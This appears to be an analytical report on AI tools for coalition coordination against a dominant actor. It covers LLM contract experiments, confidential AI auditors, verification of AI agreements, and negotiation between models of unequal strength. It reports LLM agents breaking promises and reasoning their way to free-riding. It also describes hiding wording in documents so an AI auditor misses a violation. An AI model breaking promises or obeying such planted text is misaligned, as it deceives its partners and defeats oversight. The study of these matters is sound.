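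A coalition might see a similar improvement if its members replaced delegates that earned them little. But replacing delegates would not help if a member's real interests lay with the dominant actor. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all of these mechanisms, as it does with conditional promises.

### Contracts in code and in plain language

The contracts in *CoopEval* only had to cover a few possible moves. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a longer game, CT-Bench, in which a contract can leave things out. Two agents cross a small board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour to enter each one. One agent starts with red chips and the other with blue. An agent that reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, while one that fails earns nothing. The agents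 can promise to pay for some of each other's squares and later refuse. Without contracts, six models broke an average of 32 percent of these promises, ranging from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues added three kinds of contract, each negotiated before the first move. A code contract listed the squares that each agent would supply chips for, and the game transferred the chips automatically. An agent that had run out of the promised chips scored zero. A plain-language contract was the agents' conversation, which a separate model reread before every move to judge whether the agreement covered that move. Under a points contract, an agent that reached the goal gave part of its final score to the other agent.

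On boards where each agent needed the other's chips, both agents finished in 79 percent of games with a code contract, 61 percent with no contract, and 46 percent with a plain-language contract.

Agents with plain-language contracts seem to have done poorly because they treated a partial agreement as if it were complete. Their terms were no worse than those in code contracts, since both kinds covered about 2.6 squares per game. The agents needed four between them, so they had to arrange the rest along the way. Those with plain-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many of these extra deals as those with code contracts. When they turned one down, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent under code contracts. Bad judging doesn't explain the result, since the judge made only three errors in the 1,155 moves it approved.

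A coalition could do the same after signing a joint declaration that left important duties unassigned. A precise list of obligations would make the gaps easier to see. But Wyse and colleagues warn that code contracts may do worse in volatile settings where the parties can't foresee every outcome. A coalition facing an opponent that adapts to its plans would be in such a setting.

On unequal boards, one agent could reach the goal alone and the other could not. Code contracts raised the weaker agent's average reward by 68 percent but made no significant difference to the stronger one's. In about half of these contracts, both agents promised to cover the same number of squares, so the stronger agent was not using its position to get better terms. Only 6 percent of the unequal boards left both agents better off than they could have been without interacting. The strongest member of a coalition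 may likewise see little reason to sign an even-handed contract.

On 39 percent of unequal boards, the points contract entitled only one agent to points from the other. In a test with GPT-4.1, the stronger agent negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when the two agents could see each other's positions, but only 5.1 when they could not. Coalition members that depend heavily on a deal may therefore get better terms by hiding how much they need it. The agent that spoke first also had an advantage, securing about 60 percent of the negotiated points even on boards where neither side was stronger.

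The one advantage of points contracts was fewer broken promises near the goal. On some boards, one agent controlled the squares next to the goal and no longer needed its partner once it had secured its own route. Without a contract, such agents broke 30 percent of their promises at those squares, a pattern much like the late betrayals in Diplomacy. A points contract reduced the rate to 21 percent because it could give the agent a stake in its partner reaching the goal.

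### What the experiments take for granted

The four lines of research differ in how many players they involved and how they enforced promises:

| Experiment | Players | Parties to each contract | What enforces a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching and Gifting | 3 | 2 | The game blocks other moves or imposes a fine |
| Diplomacy | 7 | 2 | The game blocks other moves, or players retaliate |
| Four social dilemmas | 2 in three games, 3 in one | All players | The game makes the payments or acts for those who delegate |
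| CT-Bench | 2 | 2 | The game transfers chips or points |

These results all depend on working enforcement, except those from Diplomacy without binding contracts. The game records what every player does and can take away points or block a move. No player can hide a breach, bribe the enforcer or leave with its winnings. Even in the Diplomacy games without enforcement, every player sees every move. A coalition of governments or companies would have to build this kind of monitoring and enforcement before it could expect similar results.

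None of the experiments tested a single contract among more than three parties. Diplomacy had seven players, but each contract bound only two of them, so an alliance of four would have needed six contracts. No experiment included a player that was stronger than each of the others and was trying to break up the others' agreement.

### Punishment without an enforcer

If no court can enforce a coalition's agreement, its members might try to punish defectors themselves. In the ten-actor example, suppose seven refusals are enough and all ten actors have promised to refuse. A secret defector ends with 5 instead of 2, so the other nine could deter it by jointly imposing a loss of more than 3, or a little over a third of a unit each. But if punishers lose anything by punishing, each of the nine would prefer to leave it to the other eight, which is the same free-riding problem the punishment was meant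 to solve.

The Diplomacy agents punished because their designers had programmed them to. Language models that choose for themselves whether to punish have been much less effective. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents contributed to a shared pool and could then pay to penalise one another. This option raises people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens, but it did not increase cooperation among the agents at any model size, and those who contributed more were punished more. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found in 2025 that traditional models with access to costly sanctions sustained contribution rates of 69 to 94 percent, while reasoning models sustained only 27 to 63 percent and explicitly reasoned their way to free-riding.

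A coalition could collect deposits in advance instead of relying on its members' willingness to punish defectors. Each of the ten actors might place 3.5 with a neutral party and lose it for defecting. A defector certain to lose its deposit would end with 1.5, less than the 2 it would get by staying loyal.

Penalties can make AI agents keep their agreements, but agents may promise less if the penalties are too high. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) simulated four identical countries that learned to propose, accept and honour climate agreements. Agreements without penalties did little to stop free-riding. With a low penalty, the countries earned more overall but still broke between 5 and 15 of 69 commitments. Medium and high penalties both ended the violations, but under the high penalty the countries avoided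 ambitious promises. Their average accepted commitment was at most 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with as much as 0.83 under the medium penalty. Results varied considerably across the three runs at each penalty level, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

In that simulation, the penalty followed every breach. If the ten actors had only a 50 percent chance of catching a defector, the deposit would have to exceed 6 to deter one. With a 10 percent chance, it would have to exceed 30, which is fifteen times what each loyal member gains from the coalition. With a deposit that large, even a 7 percent risk of losing it through a false accusation would leave a loyal member worse off, on average, for joining.

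## Can compliance be checked and penalties applied without exposing members' secrets?

A deposit deters cheating only if somebody can find out who cheated, and the evidence is usually in records that members want to keep private. A company that has promised to refuse the dominant actor's terms could prove it kept its word by showing the other members its contracts, accounts and messages. But some of those members may be its competitors, and what they learn might reach the dominant actor. Forethought proposes a confidential AI auditor that would read the records instead.

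In this design, two organisations jointly hire the auditor and agree on the questions it will answer about one of them. A coalition might ask whether a member has made any deal with the dominant actor since the pledge took effect. The auditor reads all of that member's data and requests anything important that seems to be missing. It reports its answers to both organisations, along with how good its access was and whether it encountered any attempts to distort its conclusions. It then deletes the data.

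The statement about access matters because an auditor can't find what the records leave out. A member could arrange its deal with the dominant actor by phone, or hand over a doctored archive. Forethought thinks checking an institution that manipulates its own data is much harder than checking a cooperative one. It suggests developers start with a system that tries to tell whether its environment is real or fake.

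A LessWrong post, *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, describes a basic prototype in which an open-weight language model, which anyone can download and inspect, runs inside secure hardware. Before any data goes in, both parties sign a plan that fixes the inputs, prompts, code and outputs. The plan can restrict the output to a single yes or no. A weekly yes-or-no check would release at most 52 bits a year, about as much information as seven typed characters.

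If the auditor is an open model, both sides can study it, but a dishonest member can also practise on its own copy and might find wording that, hidden in a document, makes the auditor miss a violation. A commenter on the post suggests a closed model, which would be harder to practise against. The member might then fear that the model would leak secrets through its verdicts, for instance by raising a false alarm whenever a particular technique was in use. To address this, the commenter proposes using five models from five countries and releasing only the findings that a majority of them share. The commenter also objects to letting members submit their own data, and would rather have the auditor query their computers directly.

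### Trusting the machine that does the checking

Members need assurance that the auditor runs the agreed program and leaks nothing. Secure hardware is the most practical way to provide it. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a record at start-up of the software it has loaded, and a remote party can compare this record with the program it approved.

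The protection need not slow computing much. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips with the protection on and off. With it on, running a language model was about 1 to 3 percent slower with well-configured software and 30 to 40 percent slower with poorly configured software. Training was 10 to 13 percent slower. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in low figures, but the comparison was well controlled. They did not test whether the protection withstands attack.

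Current versions are a poor fit for the largest models, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers. This is a bigger obstacle to inspecting a member's most advanced AI system than to reading the member's contracts, because a smaller model might be enough for the contracts.

Physical attacks are a more serious weakness. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct, and that the guarantee assumes the machine's host will not attack the chip. *πCreds* (2026) reports that attackers with physical access can extract the key that signs attestations, which makes the attestations worthless. A member that hosts the auditor on its own premises has this access, as well as the strongest motive to tamper.

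Harack (2026) judges in *AI Verification* that today's secure hardware is probably good enough to protect commercial AI models but not state secrets, because it wasn't designed to withstand a great power. He points to a pilot in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic jointly inspected code and ran it on private data from more than one of them. A coalition of companies could start with this technology now, but governments would need something more secure.

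A zero-knowledge proof shows that a specified computation produced a given result, without revealing the private data involved. It removes the need to trust a chip maker but relies on cryptographic assumptions that could turn out to be wrong. Anyone can check such a proof within seconds, but producing one takes far longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one system needs almost 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Another system takes two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

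Proofs are getting faster. The fastest system that Xia and colleagues list, from a commercial vendor, proves 53 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a faster alternative to a full proof, which took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. Its method commits to the whole computation in about 6 milliseconds and then reveals the values along a path through the network. Those values include some of the model's weights, so the member gives up a little secrecy.

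The remaining option is an isolated machine that both sides inspect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. While a member's own computers work, trusted equipment records short fingerprints of the data and passes only these to the other side. The member later brings the data to the neutral centre. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprints, run the other side's tests, which can also stay secret, and release only the results.

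*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would take such fingerprints of all data entering or leaving a data centre. Passive splitters in the optical cables would let each side monitor the equipment it doesn't trust, so they wouldn't need a processor that both trust. The team estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a few months' work by a small group of engineers, excluding the neutral data centre and its guards. For members unwilling to send data to a shared site, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which confidential data never leaves the monitored facility, even in encrypted form.

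Inspectors can catch repeated misreporting by checking a random sample of records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if a member has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks will expose it with 96 percent probability, however many records there are. This works well for AI training, where a large violation leaves many false records, but it is unlikely to catch a single decisive betrayal, such as one secret contract. If that contract is among a million documents, 3,200 random checks have about a 0.3 percent chance of finding it, so an auditor would have to read them all to be sure of finding it.

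### What inspectors can check in an AI agreement

Agreements about AI development are the best-studied case. A coalition might need one among its own members, or it might win one as a concession from the dominant actor and then have to verify compliance.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into four claims that an inspector must confirm: the member's declarations are accurate, its declared work follows the rules, its known data centres did no undeclared work, and it has no hidden data centres. A violator will exploit whichever claim is hardest to confirm, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check.

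Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks, each of which could in principle check all four claims by itself. One uses security features inside the AI chips, another taps the data that passes between chips, and a third measures the chips' power use and other physical signals. If a member's declared work accounts for only 70 percent of the computing its chips appear to have done, inspectors would ask about the rest. The other three layers rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

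The verification layers that depend on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Chip security features have a mixed record, and fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of chips. Equipment outside the chips would be easier to add, but the strongest network taps would require redesigning the hardware around the chips.

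Scher and Thiergart (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Most of the methods they review need years of development, but inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as ready for use, but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't be continuous. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) adds checks that reveal even less, such as comparing a buyer's declared use of its chips with its line of business.

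Scher and Thiergart also favour a method that needs no access to a member's code. Inspectors would allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry a model's answers to users but not the much larger flow of data needed to join a big training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing technology.

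What members agree to also affects how well they can check it. Harack and colleagues compared several kinds of agreement:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same limit |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
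| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A coalition that built a shared AI system could already check its members' contributions, because members of a joint institution can see how it uses their resources. Promises about what each member does in its own data centres are much harder to check.

### How undeclared activity escapes

Except for those that rely on people, these methods work best on computers that inspectors already know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden data centres is the part of verification most likely to fail. It cites the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. A separate Epoch AI catalogue, limited to large sites, linked only 15 percent of the chips to particular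 facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million of the 4.5 million chips not yet linked to an owner.

Satellites can usually spot a data centre with computing power equivalent to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. A data centre a tenth that size uses the same kind of coolers as a hospital or hotel, and one equivalent to 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive exterior. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from one open study, in which a classifier found every facility above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that an owner actively hiding a site could keep even 10,000 to 100,000 chips secret.

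Small sites matter more as AI methods improve, because the same capability needs fewer chips. Developers can also spread a training run across several sites. As *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out, they could use a small secret data centre to invent better algorithms as well as run them. Monitoring could still stop anyone from using those algorithms in the largest known data centres.

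For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines and memory those chips require, so inspectors could follow each new chip to a declared site. If that worked, inspectors would need to search only for chips made before the agreement.

The other main check on secret projects is that people who know about them may report them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from MIRI, notes that even a data centre's air-conditioning technicians and hardware suppliers know something about it. The draft predicts that whistleblowers will come forward, since states would sign such an agreement only if many people already feared AI. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's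 Gemini, any of whom might talk. But they warn that as AI takes over more of the work, a secret project will need fewer people.

### How large the deposit must be

A coalition's penalties must allow for these gaps. Suppose each member places a deposit *D* in escrow. A member that cheats gains *g*, and the auditor catches it with probability *p*. If the auditor never accuses the innocent, the deposit deters cheating only when *p* × *D* exceeds *g*. With the ten actors' gain of 3 from secretly defecting and a 90 percent chance of detection, the deposit must exceed 3.33.

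The relevant *p* is the chance of catching a member that cheats by the best method available to it. If the auditor would spot a false declaration 90 percent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 percent, a cheating member that could build a hidden data centre would do so, and the deposit would have to exceed 10.

False alarms also raise the required deposit, because they make loyalty less rewarding. Suppose the auditor wrongly accuses 5 percent of loyal members, and every accused member forfeits its deposit. A loyal member can then expect 2 minus 5 percent of the deposit, while a cheat can expect 5 minus 90 percent of it. Loyalty becomes the better choice only when the deposit exceeds 3 divided by 0.85, or about 3.53. A deposit of 3.5, which was enough with certain detection and no false accusations, is now slightly too small.

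### False alarms and appeals

In a larger coalition, false alarms can outnumber true ones. If 50 members face the same payoffs and two of them cheat, each round of audits produces an average of 1.8 true alarms (90 percent of 2) and 2.4 false ones (5 percent of 48). Only 43 percent of the accused are guilty. That share falls to 27 percent if just one member cheats, and if nobody does, all the alarms are false. As deposits deter more cheating, a larger share of the alarms will therefore be false.

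False accusations could destroy the trust that the auditor was supposed to create. With monthly audits and independent errors, a loyal member has a 46 percent chance of being falsely accused at least once in a year. If it lost a deposit of 3.6 each time, it would lose 2.16 a year on average, more than the 2 it gains from the refusal. If that gain covered only one year, the member would do better to stay out. Suspicion does harm even without penalties, as the false warnings about saboteurs in Berdoz and colleagues' experiment showed.

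Appeals can remove many false alarms. The LessWrong post proposes giving an accused member a fixed time to add context or suggest another question whose answer would clear the member. The auditor would examine this material inside the same secure hardware, so the appeal would not expose the member's records either. A dishonest member might keep changing its story until one version succeeded, so the system would record every appeal, including failed ones, in a public ledger.

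Suppose appeals clear 90 percent of the wrongly accused but also let 10 percent of detected cheats go free. The table compares these appeals with having a second auditor re-examine everyone the first accuses, assuming both auditors have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently.

| Procedure | True alarms | False alarms | Share of accused who are guilty | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
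| First alarm is final | 1.8 | 2.4 | 43% | 3.53 |
| Accused members can appeal | 1.62 | 0.24 | 87% | 3.73 |
| Second auditor must agree | 1.62 | 0.12 | 93% | 3.72 |

Either procedure makes an accusation far more credible and requires only a slightly larger deposit. But two copies of the same model would probably make the same mistakes, so the second auditor should be a different model or a person.

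The LessWrong post assumes that a wrongly accused member will always have evidence that clears it, which seems too optimistic. A member accused of making a secret verbal promise to the dominant actor may be unable to prove that it didn't. Forethought would let a member pay a small fee for a deeper automated review, or a larger one to involve human auditors. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear evidence in steps, from a request for clarification to a closer investigation or a partial penalty. A coalition could likewise freeze a deposit at the first alarm and confiscate it only after a review.

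### What automated enforcement cannot reach

An automated contract relies on an outside source of facts, called an oracle, to determine whether a condition has been met. The oracle might be a trade database or the AI auditor's report. If the oracle is wrong, the contract will carry out the wrong penalty, so the dominant actor has a reason to try to gain control of the oracle.

Some of the facts that matter most to a coalition may never be recorded digitally, such as a deal two ministers make over dinner. Digital evidence may also conflict. A member's customs records might show no trade with the dominant actor while a photograph shows the dominant actor's ships in the member's port. Forethought acknowledges that current AI adjudicators can't settle such conflicts, and suggests starting with disputes that take place entirely online.

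The contract also controls only the assets in escrow, so a member that deposits 3.6 can lose at most 3.6, however much its defection costs the others. If the dominant actor secretly paid it another 10 to defect, its gain from defecting would rise from 3 to 13, and under the same error rates the deposit would have to exceed 15.3 to deter it. Even deposits of 3.6 would tie up 180 across fifty members, who would gain only 100 in total if they all refused successfully. Poorer members might be unable to afford to join.

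The others would have to act outside the contract to impose a larger penalty. Baker and colleagues list trade sanctions, export controls and the withdrawal of security guarantees among the options for states. Each requires a political decision, and most hurt the states that impose them, so members would again be tempted to free-ride.

Companies might turn to the courts instead. Forethought says automated rulings are useful only if the legal system enforces them or the contract can carry them out itself. A dominant actor with influence over the courts could get them to void the coalition's contract or order the escrow holder to return a defector's deposit. Holding the money in another country would help only if the dominant actor had no power over the holder. An automated escrow with no human holder might be harder to stop, but a court could still order a member to break its pledge and punish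 the member's managers if they refused.

AI chips are a partial exception, because a contract could restrict their use without a court. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a licence confirming that their owner is complying. A coalition could use such chips to penalise a member far more heavily than by keeping its deposit. But whoever controls the licences can disable the chips. Baker and colleagues warn that an adversary could abuse this power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. If the dominant actor supplied the chips and controlled the licences, it could use this power to punish members for refusing its terms.

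## Does the side with stronger AI gain more from the same tools?

If the dominant actor has the best AI, the tools described so far could help it more than they help the coalition. Its AI negotiators could win better terms from each member, or buy members off one at a time. Several experiments show that stronger models negotiate better prices. But a single actor already makes its own decisions, so it has less need of tools that help a group decide together. This last point is supported mainly by argument.

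### Strong negotiators against weak ones

The most realistic experiment is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). For one week in December 2025, 69 of the company's San Francisco employees let AI agents trade their belongings. A model first interviewed each person for up to ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices and in what negotiating style. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat platform without consulting the employees again.

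Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus runs was real, and employees met afterward to exchange the goods their agents had traded. That run produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

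For the same item, sellers with Opus agents got $2.68 more than sellers with Haiku agents, and buyers with Opus agents paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so each difference was more than a tenth of a typical price. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals. In one case, a broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times. The agents chose whom to deal with, so some of the price difference may reflect better opportunities rather than better haggling.

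People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample this small can reveal only a large difference, though, and a few dollars are easy to overlook. A government would read a trade agreement more carefully, but it would still not know what a better negotiator could have won.

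Telling agents to bargain aggressively did not help either. These agents sold no more items than others, and they got no significantly better prices once Anthropic allowed for their owners' higher asking prices. A coalition member with a weak agent may therefore be unable to compensate by telling it to bargain harder.

Stronger models also do better in tests with simulated buyers and sellers. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models haggle over cars, electronics and property. Compared with deals in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, sellers using a weaker model (GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model) accepted prices 9.5 percent lower on average, and buyers using one paid about 2 percent more. Because a seller's costs don't fall with the price, its profit would have dropped by more than 9.5 percent.

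Weak agents also sometimes ignored their instructions. As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8 percent of cases, compared with 1.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyer agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the list price. An agent that did this in a negotiation with the dominant actor could reveal the worst terms its own side would accept.

In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the buyer's share of the gains depended heavily on the pairing. OpenAI's o3 kept 61.8 percent when it bought from DeepSeek-V3, while Gemini-2.5-Flash kept 11.6 percent when it bought from o3. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) compared six models in three bargaining games. In the buying and selling game, only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to beat its opponents in both roles. GPT-4.1 mini did worst, and when it had to divide a sum with Gemini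 that Gemini started with, Gemini kept most of the money.

### What makes a good negotiator

General capability is only a rough guide to bargaining skill. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini score similarly on general benchmarks, but Ríos and colleagues found a substantial gap in how well they negotiated. They also found that more capable models still had exploitable habits. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro negotiated, the opening offer strongly predicted the final price (rank correlation 0.91), and sellers tended to open at round numbers such as 50 whatever the item had cost them.

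Liang and Xu found that the stronger of two OpenAI models won a larger share whether it bought or sold. This pattern did not hold across models from different companies. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was one of the three flagship models in the study, yet it kept only 27.3 percent of the gains when it sold to the other two. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason shortened its negotiations without changing how the sides split the gains. However, both sides had the extra time, so the test did not measure what happens when only one side has it.

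Patience mattered far more than having the stronger AI. Liang and Xu told both agents how much value each side would lose with every extra round. Those losses accounted for 90 percent of the variation the experiment could explain in how the agents split the gains. When flagship models from different companies negotiated, buyers took 80.6 percent of the gains if they were the patient side and 46.1 percent if the seller was.

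A coalition member can easily tell its delegate to be patient, but the other side has to believe that the delegate will wait. In the experiment, neither side had reason to doubt this, because the researchers had announced how patient both sides were. A dominant actor that knows a member is running out of money will be harder to convince. Bargaining power therefore depends partly on who has the reserves to wait, which probably favours the dominant actor whatever AI the two sides use.

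Training can give a small model skills that much larger ones lack. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to buy everyday products. The buyer had a secret budget and the seller a secret cost. The buyer's score was the share of the gap between budget and cost that it saved, so it scored 1 for paying only the seller's cost and 0 for spending its whole budget or making no deal. It lost a full point for offering more than its budget. The buyer practised against an untrained copy of itself in about 30,000 negotiations.

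During training, the model first learned to open with very low offers, which led to deadlock, and later learned when to concede and how to persuade. In one test, it had $56 to spend on a cologne listed at $70. Before training, it opened at $50 and then jumped to $56, whereas after training it opened at $10 and paid $30.

| Buyer | Score against Qwen seller | Deals closed | Score against GPT-5.4 seller | Deals closed |
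|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 0.01 | 73.4% | −0.27 | 60.5% |
| Qwen, after training | 0.77 | 92.0% | 0.41 | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 91.8% | 0.18 | 91.4% |

The trained model had never practiced against GPT-5.4, so it had not simply learned one opponent's weaknesses. But it failed to close a quarter of its deals with that seller. If a coalition needed ten independent deals, each with a 75 percent chance of success, all ten would succeed less than 6 percent of the time, compared with about 41 percent at GPT-5.4's rate of closing deals. A member might want the trained model to negotiate with the dominant actor and a more accommodating delegate to negotiate with its partners.

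This is good evidence that haggling skill takes few resources to develop, but the buyer negotiated only over price and never faced a seller with similar training. The dominant actor could train its own negotiators the same way, starting from a better model. Bergemann and colleagues had mixed results with Qwen models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. Training the models to imitate a stronger model's negotiations roughly doubled their share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Further training by trial and error recovered the lost deals but reduced the models' share somewhat.

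A coalition could start from a fairly current model. In late 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available models on general benchmarks. However, the leading laboratories also have stronger unreleased models. If the dominant actor were one of those laboratories, its lead would be larger than three months.

Extra computing power can also improve bargaining, depending on how the negotiator uses it. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent draft five possible moves before each turn. The agent used a second model, which imitated the opponent's past behaviour, to simulate how the talks would continue after each move, then picked the move with the best simulated result. This raised the agent's earnings more consistently than letting it think for longer, which sometimes lowered them.

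The method needs records of the opponent's past behavior. A dominant actor that negotiates with all ten actors would learn from ten sets of talks, while each member would learn from only one unless the members pooled their records.

### Why a single actor may gain less

A coalition has to create the unity that a single actor already has. Coase argued that firms exist largely because giving an order can cost less than striking a bargain.

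Suppose each negotiation subtracts 0.5 from the payoffs in the ten-actor example. If every pair has to negotiate, the ten actors lose 22.5 over 45 negotiations, more than the 20 they would gain by refusing together, so the coalition never forms. The dominant actor needs only ten negotiations, one with each actor. It loses 5 on these but gains 30 from control over the ten, so it goes ahead. If AI cuts the loss per negotiation to 0.05, the coalition loses only 2.25 and becomes worthwhile. The dominant actor saves 4.5 on deals it would have made anyway.

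Forethought expects something similar. It says that coordination tools could shift the balance of power by removing barriers to coordination, which might most benefit the actors that now face particular barriers. But it also says that some actors might get the tools earlier or get better versions, and it does not estimate which effect would be larger.

The argument is weaker when the dominant actor faces many small parties. Bargaining separately with a million suppliers would cost a company too much, so it offers them all the same standard terms. With cheap AI negotiators, it could find out how little each supplier would accept. The best negotiator in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3, worked in much the same way and got more from softer buyers. It took 67.7 percent of the gains when selling to a copy of itself and 88.4 percent when selling to Gemini-2.5-Flash. Standard terms protect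 the weakest suppliers from this, and they would lose that protection if the company bargained with each of them.

A large government or company is also less unified than in the example. Its departments compete and conceal information from one another, and AI could help its leaders coordinate them. But those leaders can also order a department to cooperate, which a coalition can't do with its members.

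### Computing power, numbers and access

The dominant actor's advantage differs from tool to tool. In negotiation, better models and more computing power help it mostly by lowering the price it pays. When all ten actors must refuse, a loyal member gains 2, so the dominant actor can break the coalition by paying any one of them slightly more than 2, and with 30 at stake it would be willing to pay far more. A skilled negotiator might pay 3 for the defection and a mediocre one 15, but either would break the coalition. To protect itself, the coalition would have to make defection cost more than the dominant actor is willing to pay, which better haggling would not achieve.

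A gap between the coalition's own delegates would be easier to fix. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes two remedies that others have proposed for unequal agents, and presents neither as easy. The first is to guarantee everyone a baseline service, and the second is to certify agents' abilities so that each deals only with others of similar skill. A coalition could adopt the first by giving every member the same well-trained delegate. The second would not help against the dominant actor, because the members cannot choose a weaker opponent.

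Forethought is concerned that the tools might favour the wealthy because of the computing power that facilitation, arbitration and negotiation could use. This cost is probably a minor obstacle for a coalition of governments or sizeable companies. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, found that the cheaper models GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 could sustain relatively long negotiations for much less money than Claude Opus models, although long negotiations do not necessarily succeed. Even small fees might matter to a movement of poor households, and somebody would have to pay for a shared service.

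A conditional pledge depends on getting enough signers whom the dominant actor cannot do without. A program that counts signatures and declares a contract in force needs almost no computing power, and a frontier model would not do this better. A single actor has no use for a pledge that protects signers from acting alone, though it can make other binding promises and may be able to make them first. Contracts may also help the weaker party more, as in the CT-Bench experiments, where code contracts raised the weaker agent's reward but not the stronger agent's.

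Monitoring depends on access, so a weaker model that can read all of a member's contracts will find more than a stronger one that can read only its press releases. Coalition members can give an auditor this access voluntarily, while the dominant actor would have to demand it, buy it or break in. The dominant actor would have a large advantage if the members' records, chips or auditing software relied on systems it supplied, and it might then be able to tamper with the results as well as read them.

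Access to the tools may matter more than their quality. If members rely on the dominant actor's models to negotiate, it can cut them off as soon as they organise against it. An open-weight model running on a member's own computers would be weaker but harder to take away. In most negotiations, that independence would easily justify being three months behind, given how much skill can be added through training.

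### When the coalition is a plot

A would-be ruler also needs other people. A coup requires officers who will move their units, and a price-fixing cartel requires companies that will keep their prices high. These officers and companies face the same problem as the ten actors, since an officer who moves alone may end up in prison. A pledge that takes effect only when enough others have joined would reassure plotters as well as citizens.

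Some tools might help plotters more than lawful groups. Courts already enforce ordinary contracts but not agreements to fix prices, so escrow that pays out automatically would give a cartel a way to enforce its agreement. Plotters also risk exposure each time they approach someone. If each person has a 5 percent chance of reporting them, approaching ten people exposes the plot about 40 percent of the time. A confidential matching service could remove much of that risk by revealing a shared interest only when both people had declared it.

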